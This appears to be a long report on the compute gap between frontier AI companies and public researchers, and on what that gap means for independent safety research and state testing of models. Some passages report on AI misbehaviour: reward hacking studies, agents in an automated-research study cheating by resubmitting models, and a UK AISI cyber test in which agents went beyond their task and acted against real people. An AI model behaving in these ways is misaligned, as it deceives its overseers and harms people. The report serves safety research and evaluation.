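Capital spending gives even earlier warning because companies pay for some things years before they can use them. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that part of Google's roughly $180 billion budget goes to deposits for power turbines needed in 2028 and 2029, and part to building data centres for 2027. A cut in 2027 would therefore slow growth mainly from 2028 on.

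Plans for the next few months are more reliable. SemiAnalysis tracks data centres site by site, and its end-of-2026 forecast for the big cloud companies' own North American sites changed by only about 1% over six months. Plans for public compute have been much less reliable.

Estimates of past years change too, so each comparison should use a single edition of the data. In January 2026, Epoch AI's database showed just over 15 million H100e worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Its later figure for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Someone comparing the January figure with a later total could mistake part of that revision for growth.

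Public compute is harder to track, but governments could fix this cheaply by reporting how many chips of each type their machines have, what share of machine time goes to AI research and how much of the demand they turn away. Britain made a start in November 2026, when it published a first evaluation of the AI Research Resource by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon reports that the evaluation covers the machines' set-up and early operation.

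## Does less compute mean falling behind?

Public researchers are less far behind than the ratio of chips suggests, mostly because they can use models that companies have trained. At the end of 2025, the open public machines had as much compute as the five frontier developers had about 2.6 years earlier (own calculation). The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about three to seven months on most measures. But these models are little help to researchers who need to run large experiments or want to study behaviour that only the newest closed models show.

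### From a ratio to a time lag

Suppose that private frontier compute is G times public compute and grows g-fold a year. Going back L years divides the frontier's compute by g^L. The frontier therefore had what the public has now when g^L was equal to G, which gives the lag:

L = ln(G) ÷ ln(g)

For a hundredfold gap and fourfold growth, L = 4.61 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 3.3 years.

That is the lag to the same compute. The lag to the same capability is shorter, because today's public researchers can use better methods than the frontier had L years ago. If methods become *a* times as efficient each year and everyone can use them:

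L = ln(G) ÷ ln(g × a)

With sixfold gains in efficiency, the lag in the same example falls to 4.61 ÷ 3.18 ≈ 1.4 years.

However, companies don't publish everything. If the public learns each method *s* years late, the gap is effectively a^s times as wide, so G × a^s replaces G in the formula. The table shows the lag in years for a hundredfold gap (own calculations).

| Frontier growth per year | Compute only | Methods improve 3-fold, shared | Methods improve 6-fold, shared | 6-fold, public a year late |
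|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 times | 6.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

If the companies' compute grows slowly, a hundredfold lead puts the public more years behind, because the companies needed more years to build up that lead.

Growth is unlikely to stay constant, so the formula needs the average growth rate over the whole lag. On the central path, public machines have 700,000 H100e at the end of 2030, which the companies had around the middle of 2024. That is a lag of 6.5 years. Using only the 1.5-fold growth expected in 2030 would give 14 years. If methods improve sixfold a year and everyone shares them, the lag in reaching the same capability grows from about 1.2 years in 2025 to 2.5 years in 2030 (own calculations).

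At their expected pace of growth, public machines would reach the companies' 2025 compute only around 2037 (own calculation), an even longer wait than in the past.

### How fast methods improve

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper first puts 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Its statistical model estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

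They then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability and F is its training compute in FLOP. The slope k shows how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same, and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, where Meta had used the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of:

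exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on which LLaMA generation is used to set the slope. The first gives fivefold gains a year, the second fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold, though Ho and colleagues trust that last result least. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year. With a hundredfold compute gap and compute growing fourfold a year, that range puts the lag between 0.9 and 3.3 years (own calculation).

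Other estimates do little to narrow this range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives gains of two to six times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times. An older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a gain of about 2.7 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares that estimate with evidence from the price of running open-weight models, where better algorithms cut the cost of a fixed score on science questions about 3.2-fold a year. A reasonable working range is three to six times a year.

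Progress may have sped up since these researchers collected their data. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict OpenAI's own code after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute could explain part of that, and the measure leaves out any gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. Faster progress shortens the public's lag only if the methods behind it become public, and the lag grows if OpenAI found those methods and keeps them secret.

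### Who benefits from better methods

Some methods may also be less useful to people with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where the past decade's efficiency gains came from. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from a small model and retrained it, the improvements together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

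They then trained models of several sizes to see whether any of the gains grew with scale. The main gain that did came from switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. By extending these trends to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured in logarithms, 88% of it came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at large scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only twentyfold.

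This result is weaker evidence that academics are falling behind than it looks. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 10^16 operations in about 25 seconds, and eight can perform almost 10^22 in a month, close to the scale at which the large gains appear (own calculations). So academic groups already benefit from the Transformer. The study doesn't cover methods found since 2023, which may need far more compute than academics have. Its figures for 2023 are also a long extrapolation, because its largest models had under 30 million parameters.

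Even if the pattern is real, it may not be inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that methods favour large scale because companies kept scaling up and so looked for methods that work at large scale. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find better ways to use small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a study of 809 models, suggests that catching up is much easier than leading. Training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell about 50-fold over the study period. The data end in March 2025, so they can't show whether compute still matters as much at the frontier.

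Mertens and colleagues also estimated how much companies gain from their own methods and data. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much, though the largest differences are among small models. If a public laboratory were 60 times less efficient than the frontier, it would lag by 2.7 years in the hundredfold example, instead of 1.4 years with shared methods (own calculation).

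### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models let researchers skip most of this lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open model with the first public closed model to match its score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

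The lag changes with every release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell further behind each day after that. It also depends on what one tests:

- **General capability.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds 4.4 months when it compares the length of the tasks that models can complete.
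- **Cybersecurity.** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measured four to seven months for two slightly older models. That was narrower than the six to ten months it had found through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*
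- **Private tests.** *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that uses 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret, compared with four to six on public ones.

The last result is a reason to distrust the shortest lags. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in training data. All these comparisons also count from a closed model's release, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag behind the companies' own researchers is therefore longer, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

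Training compute doesn't explain the differences between these models well. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The model scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with about eleven times as much compute, and xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 with about 86 times as much (own calculations; Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for both closed models speculative). Kimi K2.5 used slightly less compute than Apertus, the Swiss universities' model. A public machine can therefore supply enough compute for the final run of a strong open-weight model, though the run also depends on data, staff and earlier experiments.

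Developers behind the frontier may get some of their efficiency from the leaders' compute. They can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and so get part of the benefit of the stronger model's training run without paying for it.

### A capability on loan

Companies trained nearly all the leading open-weight models, so a short lag is weak evidence of what public institutions could build. The public can keep the weights it has downloaded, but future releases depend on company strategy and the law. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

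If companies stopped publishing weights, the public's lag would grow by a day every day until public researchers could train a better model themselves. The formula gives a lag of roughly one to three years at that point, depending on the date and on how quickly methods spread. That range may be optimistic, because it assumes that public researchers would pool their machines and match the companies' skill.

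Downloaded weights are also incomplete for research, because they don't show how training produced the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for the training data. The best models are also hard to run. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of 14 H100s at 8 bits per parameter (own calculation). A group with eight H100s would have to compress the model to about 4 bits per parameter, which would leave little memory to spare.

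### What appears first in closed models

Even a lag of a few months matters for some questions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack programs from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind. During those months, most outside researchers could not examine such a model.

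This is only one case, and Anthropic, which employs Fasano's team, has an interest in the comparison. But government testers also find the strongest abilities in closed models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it was released, but that it was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

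A five-month wait is short for research on how language models represent facts, but it would be too long for deciding whether the newest model is safe to release.

### Experiments need compute too

Reaching the frontier's past capability is also different from making new discoveries, which takes experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much good judgement can make up for scarce compute. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data. Each participant decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent ran them on one H100 for at most 40 hours of chip time.

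The study compared participants by the compute each needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03 times the experts' efficiency. On identical hardware, the choice of experiments therefore made the strongest model about 85 times as efficient as the weakest, which is twice the gap ratio at the end of 2025.

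Extra compute often helped little. After the first 30 hours, only 43% of runs by Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, and 21% of runs by GPT-5 improved their result. A small group with good ideas can get a lot out of one chip.

Judgement seems less likely to close the gap, because companies can also hire good researchers and use the best models. If everyone becomes twice as efficient, the ratio stays the same. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a researcher who relies on an open-weight model three or four months behind might get only half as much out of each experiment as a company does (own inference, assuming that open models follow the same trend). The effective gap would then be wider than the gap in chips.

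The tasks also leave out the research for which compute matters most. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems on which an expert could make good progress with one H100, and they note that frontier work uses far more compute. They also gave participants a clear score to aim for. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks that could be chance. The experiments they measured were run one after another. More chips let a company try many ideas at once, but it still needs time to learn from one result before planning the next.

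For experiments of this size, the companies' advantage is mainly that they can run more of them. A group with eight H100s could run 144 in a month if each took the full 40 hours, while OpenAI could have run about 540,000 in a day on the research chips it had at the end of 2025. But a large experiment that needs 10,000 H100s for a week would take three days on JUPITER if nobody else used it, and 24 years on the group's eight chips (own calculations). Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods look unremarkable until somebody tries them at large scale, so a researcher who can't run the large experiment may never learn that it was worth running.

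## What does the gap mean for independent safety research?

Most safety research outside the companies is cheap by their standards. The recent published studies described below needed from less than $400 to about $270,000 worth of computing. The gap matters most to researchers who want to train models from scratch, or to retrain open-weight models as large as today's best. For many other questions, the main obstacle is that the newest models belong to companies. Compute could become a bigger obstacle if AI agents take over much of the research, because a group's output would then depend on how many agents it could afford to run.

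The costs below are this report's calculations unless a source is cited. They use two prices for an hour of H100 time: $1.95, which Epoch AI assumed for 2024, and $4.50, which Google agreed to pay SpaceX in 2026.

### Questioning a model from outside

The simplest method is to send a model questions through a paid interface and grade its answers. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 frontier models this way on 904 scenarios in which good behaviour has a drawback, such as honesty that risks embarrassment. An AI system scored the answers, and human judges checked the scoring.

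The whole comparison takes 21,696 conversations. If each one used 10,000 tokens, including scoring, at $10 per million tokens, the total would cost about $2,200. A university can afford that without owning any chips, and it can test the companies' own public models.

Testing long tasks costs far more. If each scenario required an AI agent to use 10 million tokens, running them all would cost about $2.2 million.

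### Studying the inside of an open-weight model

A model's interface shows only its inputs and outputs. Outside researchers generally need an open-weight model to see the calculations in between.

Anthropic had found that its closed models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for the same ability in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters:

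1. They compared the model's internal activity on prompts that mention a concept, such as cats, with its activity on neutral prompts. The difference gave them a pattern for that concept.
2. They added the pattern while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it.
3. They asked the model whether a concept had been inserted.

When asked whether it had noticed the researchers' change, the model gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3%. The probability rose to 39.9% when the prompt also explained how a model might notice such a change, compared with 0.8% when the researchers hadn't inserted anything. The model's later middle layers carried a clear signal even when it still answered no, so a test through an interface that shows only the model's answers could have missed it.

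The experiment took about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200 to $2,700 of compute. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same explanation lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, so a result from one open-weight model may not hold for another, or for closed models. More compute would let outsiders test more open models, but it wouldn't let them repeat the experiment on Claude.

Larger models also bring engineering problems. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) used about 79 GPU-hours (less than $400 even at H100 prices), 29 of them on a consumer graphics card that ran 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters. It postponed part of the analysis of its three largest models because that part needed multi-GPU software. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general problem, since most tools for studying model internals did not work well with models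 spread across many chips.

Recording a model's internal states can also cost more than running the model. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) used three H100s for its larger models, and the work took weeks to months because saving the states slowed it down. Three H100s for two months would cost $8,400 to $19,000.

### A model with a trillion parameters

The best open-weight models are much larger than the ones in these studies. Kimi K2.6, for example, has a trillion parameters, according to DeepInfra (2026), a company that rents out access to it. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, its weights take up:

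10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 13 of them to hold the model's 1,000 gigabytes. In practice a group would use 16, because H100s usually come in servers of eight. The remaining 280 gigabytes would hold the text the model is processing and the internal states the researchers want to record.

A modest study might keep those 16 chips busy for two weeks, including failed attempts:

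16 × 24 × 14 = 5,376 H100-hours

That costs $10,500 to $24,000. Many research grants could cover it, but a group with four GPUs couldn't do the work on its own machines. Sending questions to the same model is much cheaper. DeepInfra lists prices of $1.15 to $2.15 per million tokens across nine providers, so 100 million tokens would cost $115 to $215. The price is lower because the provider spreads the cost of the chips over many customers, while a researcher who needs to alter the model's internals usually has to rent a whole copy.

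Newer chips will help. Four of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model. But if open-weight models grew tenfold by 2030, a group would need 35 of these chips to hold one.

### Creating a fault in order to study it

Some researchers train a model further so that it develops a fault, then study how the fault appears and how to remove it. Small experiments of this kind can run on one GPU. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that all its experiments ran on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory. The diagnosis and final training took about six GPU-hours for a model with 3 billion parameters.

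Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to produce many attempts at each task. *SimHack* (2026) aimed to predict, before training, when reward hacking would become detectable. Reward hacking is when a model learns to get a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. The work took 325 training runs and about 9,000 hours on A100s, the chip before the H100. This is equivalent to about 2,800 H100-hours, or $5,500 to $13,000.

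Most groups couldn't afford to use the same design on a trillion-parameter model. Updating every weight with a common training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the model would need 200 H100s. If each of the 325 runs took a day, the project would cost $3 million to $7 million. Researchers can save a lot by training only a small set of added weights, but then they can't be sure that full training would produce the same fault.

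### Training from scratch

To find out whether a trait comes from a model's original training data, researchers have to train several models that differ only in that data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much writing about AI behaving badly. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on data with most discussion of AI removed. Two others got extra documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either badly or well.

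They then gave the models scenarios that offered a choice between a good and a bad action. The model trained on ordinary data chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained on filtered data, 51% for the one given extra stories of bad behaviour, and 9% for the one given extra stories of good behaviour. The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence, because it disappeared on questions from sources that the added documents hadn't covered. The fall to 9% held up much better on those questions.

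Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours. The ordinary model came from an existing run, so the comparison needed three new runs, or 60,000 H100-hours, costing $117,000 to $270,000. The Bristol centre that operates Isambard-AI gave Tice and colleagues access to its machines. They still lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random starting points, which would have shown how much of each difference was due to chance.

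Adding the good stories only in a short final stage of one billion tokens was cheaper and worked almost as well in the study. After the usual later training, these models chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that had seen such stories throughout. The final stage would take about 36 H100-hours, so a group that can download a suitable partly trained model could test such an idea for less than $200.

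Public machines have enough total capacity for studies of this size. If AI researchers got a third of the time on open machines, and safety research got 1% of that, safety researchers would have had about 4.4 million H100-hours a year at the end of 2025. That is enough for 73 comparisons like the one by Tice and colleagues, but only one training run the size of the one for Apertus, the Swiss 70-billion-parameter model. On the central forecast for 2030, the same share would be enough for four or five Apertus-sized runs a year, or roughly one controlled comparison at that scale for the whole field.

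The table compares the four kinds of research.

| What researchers do | Example and cost | Public resources now | Public resources in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question a model | *Pressure Reveals Character*, about $2,200 | Enough | Enough for short tests, not for long tasks on many models |
| Study its internals | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, $1,200 to $2,700 | Enough up to about 70 billion parameters | Enough for larger models if groups can share them |
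| Create a fault | *SimHack*, $5,500 to $13,000 | Enough for small models | Enough for a few runs on the largest open models, not hundreds |
| Train from scratch | Tice and colleagues, $117,000 to $270,000 | Enough at 7 billion parameters, for teams that win time | About one comparison a year at 70 billion |

### What independent researchers are offered

The largest grant programme described here is the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get cloud computing and credits for using models. The programme launched with £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). Split equally among 60 projects, those credits would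 be worth about $110,000 per project, enough for one to three training runs like those of Tice and colleagues.

*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries, so about one in 13 succeeded. It also reported that a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute says that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year. The institute's separate Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project.

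The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service for studying the internals of open-weight models. It began with a $9 million grant from NSF. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and NDIF runs it on a copy of the model that is already loaded. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that many people can use the same copy and a job may last only a fraction of a second. Sharing the copy avoids most of the cost in the trillion-parameter example, where one group pays for 16 chips that often sit idle.

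NDIF's service is free, but it is small, and users need an American affiliation or collaborator. NDIF lists one server with eight H200s and six servers with four older A40s each. The eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, and a trillion-parameter model would fill nearly all of it. The models on NDIF's home page, versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 and January 2025. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, but researchers who rely on these older models are much further behind.

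The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, has a cluster of 256 A100s, equivalent to about 80 H100s. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* says that new outside users must have an AI safety grant from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and can use the cluster only for approved projects. CAIS also warns that reserving chips before conference deadlines may be impossible. The CAIS and NDIF machines together come to fewer than 100 H100e, while Anthropic's safety researchers alone had roughly 43,000, by the estimate given earlier.

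General academic awards can be larger. Harvard offers its faculty up to 64 GPUs for 30 days, according to Harvard University's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 accelerator awards request for proposals*. If those were H100s, they would be enough for two of Tice and colleagues' runs. *NERSC Opens AI for Science Call With Free Supercomputer Access* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy awards up to 10,000 hours on its Perlmutter machine's servers, which have four A100s each. That would cover about two thirds of one run. The programme is for AI in science, so a safety project might not qualify.

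Companies offer credits, free accounts and fellowships. Anthropic's safety fellowship includes roughly $60,000 of compute over four months, according to Granted, a website that lists grants. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes, six of them run by frontier developers. Nine of the ten stated who could apply, but six didn't say how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results.

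An award may also be hard to use. Lavinda won a workspace for 25 people and asked her university whether her team could use it for public data. Eighteen days later, she had received only an automatic ticket. More chips wouldn't have shortened her wait, though one case can't show how common such delays are.

Company support also raises a question of independence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities need enough capacity to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Even the Alignment Project, which a government institute leads, is partly funded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

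### When AI agents do the research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU and shared the score with the other agents.

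The agents never saw the test questions, and they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. The rules also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on another test not used in the search. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults the humans had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans, Anthropic reports. The comparison favored the agents because each person submitted an idea after at most eight hours and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The experiment is better evidence that agents can test many ideas quickly than that they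 have better ideas.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid the humans $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, and an H200 for each would add $470 to $1,080. A university could therefore repeat the search for one fault for about $1,400 to $2,000, before the cost of grading and monitoring, so the gap in compute would prevent almost nobody from doing it.

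Harder faults would cost more to study. Chen and colleagues point out that some may appear only when an agent works for days, and that finding them may take many long runs. If each test took a day on 16 H100s instead of half an hour on one chip, the same 150 attempts would need 57,600 H100-hours, or $112,000 to $259,000 for a single fault.

Bigger budgets would also buy more agents. Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, had agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. It used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including the training. At that rate, the Alignment Project's whole £27 million would keep about 190 agents running for a year. If safety work got 6% of Anthropic's research compute throughout the third quarter of 2026, the money spent on that compute could have paid for about 7,300 agents running all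 quarter.

It is unknown whether 7,300 agents would learn much more than 190. Chen and colleagues' results cover faults that researchers can already measure, and the agents need a score to improve. People still have to decide what to measure and check that the agents haven't cheated. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance.

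In one part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought that version's score on a safety audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. A group outside the company could have paid for the agent, but it couldn't have obtained the unreleased model at any price.

### Is compute the main limit?

Surveys show that most academics have little compute, but it is less clear how much this holds them back. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 6,517 papers, surveyed 229 first authors, and found that papers from institutions with more computing power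 tended to be cited more.

The same study also found that the median accepted paper used four GPUs, which shows how much researchers can do with a few chips. Both findings have weaknesses. Well-equipped universities also have famous researchers, whose papers would attract citations anyway. The sample is mostly published papers, so it can't include experiments that nobody tried because they lacked the chips. And in 46% of the cases that Hao and colleagues could check, the authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported.

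Other evidence suggests that people and money matter more than compute. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and ethics researchers ranked lack of time as the most serious resource barrier, followed by funding and access to participants. One estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. But the survey was about research with human participants, so it can't show how compute would rank in studies of models. Respondents also gave pressure to publish a low rating overall. This rating doesn't cover whether companies let researchers publish what they find.

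Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is what holds back progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Several of them work at Anthropic, where chips are plentiful, so they would notice a shortage of researchers before a shortage of compute. Stanford HAI reports that researchers move to companies partly for the chips and partly for the pay, since AI research scientists at firms such as Meta earn about $335,000 a year, compared with $113,000 for an average American computer science professor. If AI agents can do more of the research, progress will depend increasingly on compute and less on the number of human researchers.

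There is less survey evidence on access to models, but lack of access clearly limits research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A researcher with 10,000 H100s still couldn't examine those systems without permission. A company that grants access can also set conditions on what researchers publish, while anyone who studies a downloaded model can usually report what they find.

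A few thousand dollars of compute would be enough for most of the studies priced here, so time, staff and access to models probably matter more. Compute is the main limit on experiments that train large models, and it could become the main limit on automated research into faults that take days to appear.

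## What does the gap mean for state testing of frontier models?

State evaluators can test frontier models with a tiny fraction of the companies' compute. One round of tests on one model costs between a few thousand dollars and a few million, depending mostly on how long the tasks are. Early access to new models is scarcer than chips, and more money doesn't guarantee it. But the cost of testing is rising quickly, and by 2030 it could exceed the budgets governments have planned.

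### What a state evaluator does

A state evaluator tests whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it might escape human control. In a typical cyber test, the model works as an agent inside a mock company network. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next, until it succeeds or runs out of tokens.

These attempts use most of the compute, because an agent usually reprocesses its earlier work at every step. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 300 steps produces a record of 300,000 tokens but processes about 45 million (own calculation). Grading takes less compute. A simple program can check some answers, such as a password hidden in the network. For other tasks, a second model grades the record and may need to read it only once.

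Evaluators sometimes adapt a model before testing it. They may train it on similar tasks, or train it not to refuse requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. If they hold the model's weights, they also need chips in a place secure against thieves and foreign spies.

Testers also need to contain the agents they test. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. AISI was ready to resume most testing around the end of September, and more chips would not have shortened the pause by much.

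### The price of a round of tests

The basic cost is:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Take 200 tasks with 10 attempts each, 10 million tokens per attempt and a price of $10 per million tokens:

200 × 10 × 10 × $10 = $200,000

At $1.95 an hour, that money would rent about 100,000 H100-hours, which OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in three and a half minutes (own calculation).

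Repeated attempts matter because even an occasional success can be dangerous. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 tries has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (own calculation).

Actual prices per token can be much lower than the example's $10 per million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, compared with $500 for 50 million tokens at the example's price. Some attempts end early, and companies give large discounts on text the model has recently processed, which is most of what an agent reads.

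Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites another figure from an AISI paper, about $80 for the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a 100-million-token limit, or $0.80 per million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, so similar use would cost about $4 per million. The table applies these prices to the same 2,000 attempts (own calculations).

| Tokens per attempt | At $0.80 per million | At $4 per million | At $10 per million |
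|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $4,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 50 million | $80,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| 100 million | $160,000 | $800,000 | $2 million |
| 1 billion | $1.6 million | $8 million | $20 million |

Academic projects mostly run cheaper evaluations. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That is less than $2 an attempt. But running one frontier model on a single benchmark, GAIA, could cost $2,829 before discounts for repeated text. Another project, Exgentic, spent $22,000 and found that costs for identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent set-ups. The software that connects a model to its tools can therefore affect the cost more than the choice of model does.

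No comparable figure exists for METR, an American non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its costs and learned that they would be hard to interpret. METR runs each model until its score stops rising and uses plenty of extra compute to make sure it has stopped, so its costs overstate what the tasks require.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

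In its earlier cyber estimates, AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Extra tokens rarely helped then, because most agents got stuck early. Since about November 2025, new models have been able to make good use of much higher token limits. AISI has raised its limit to 50 million tokens, 20 times the old one, and to more than 100 million for the latest models.

The larger budgets change the results a lot. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, that length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A government that saw only the first result would have seriously underestimated those models.

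It would also have underestimated the pace of progress. With the smaller budget, AISI had found that the length of these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper.

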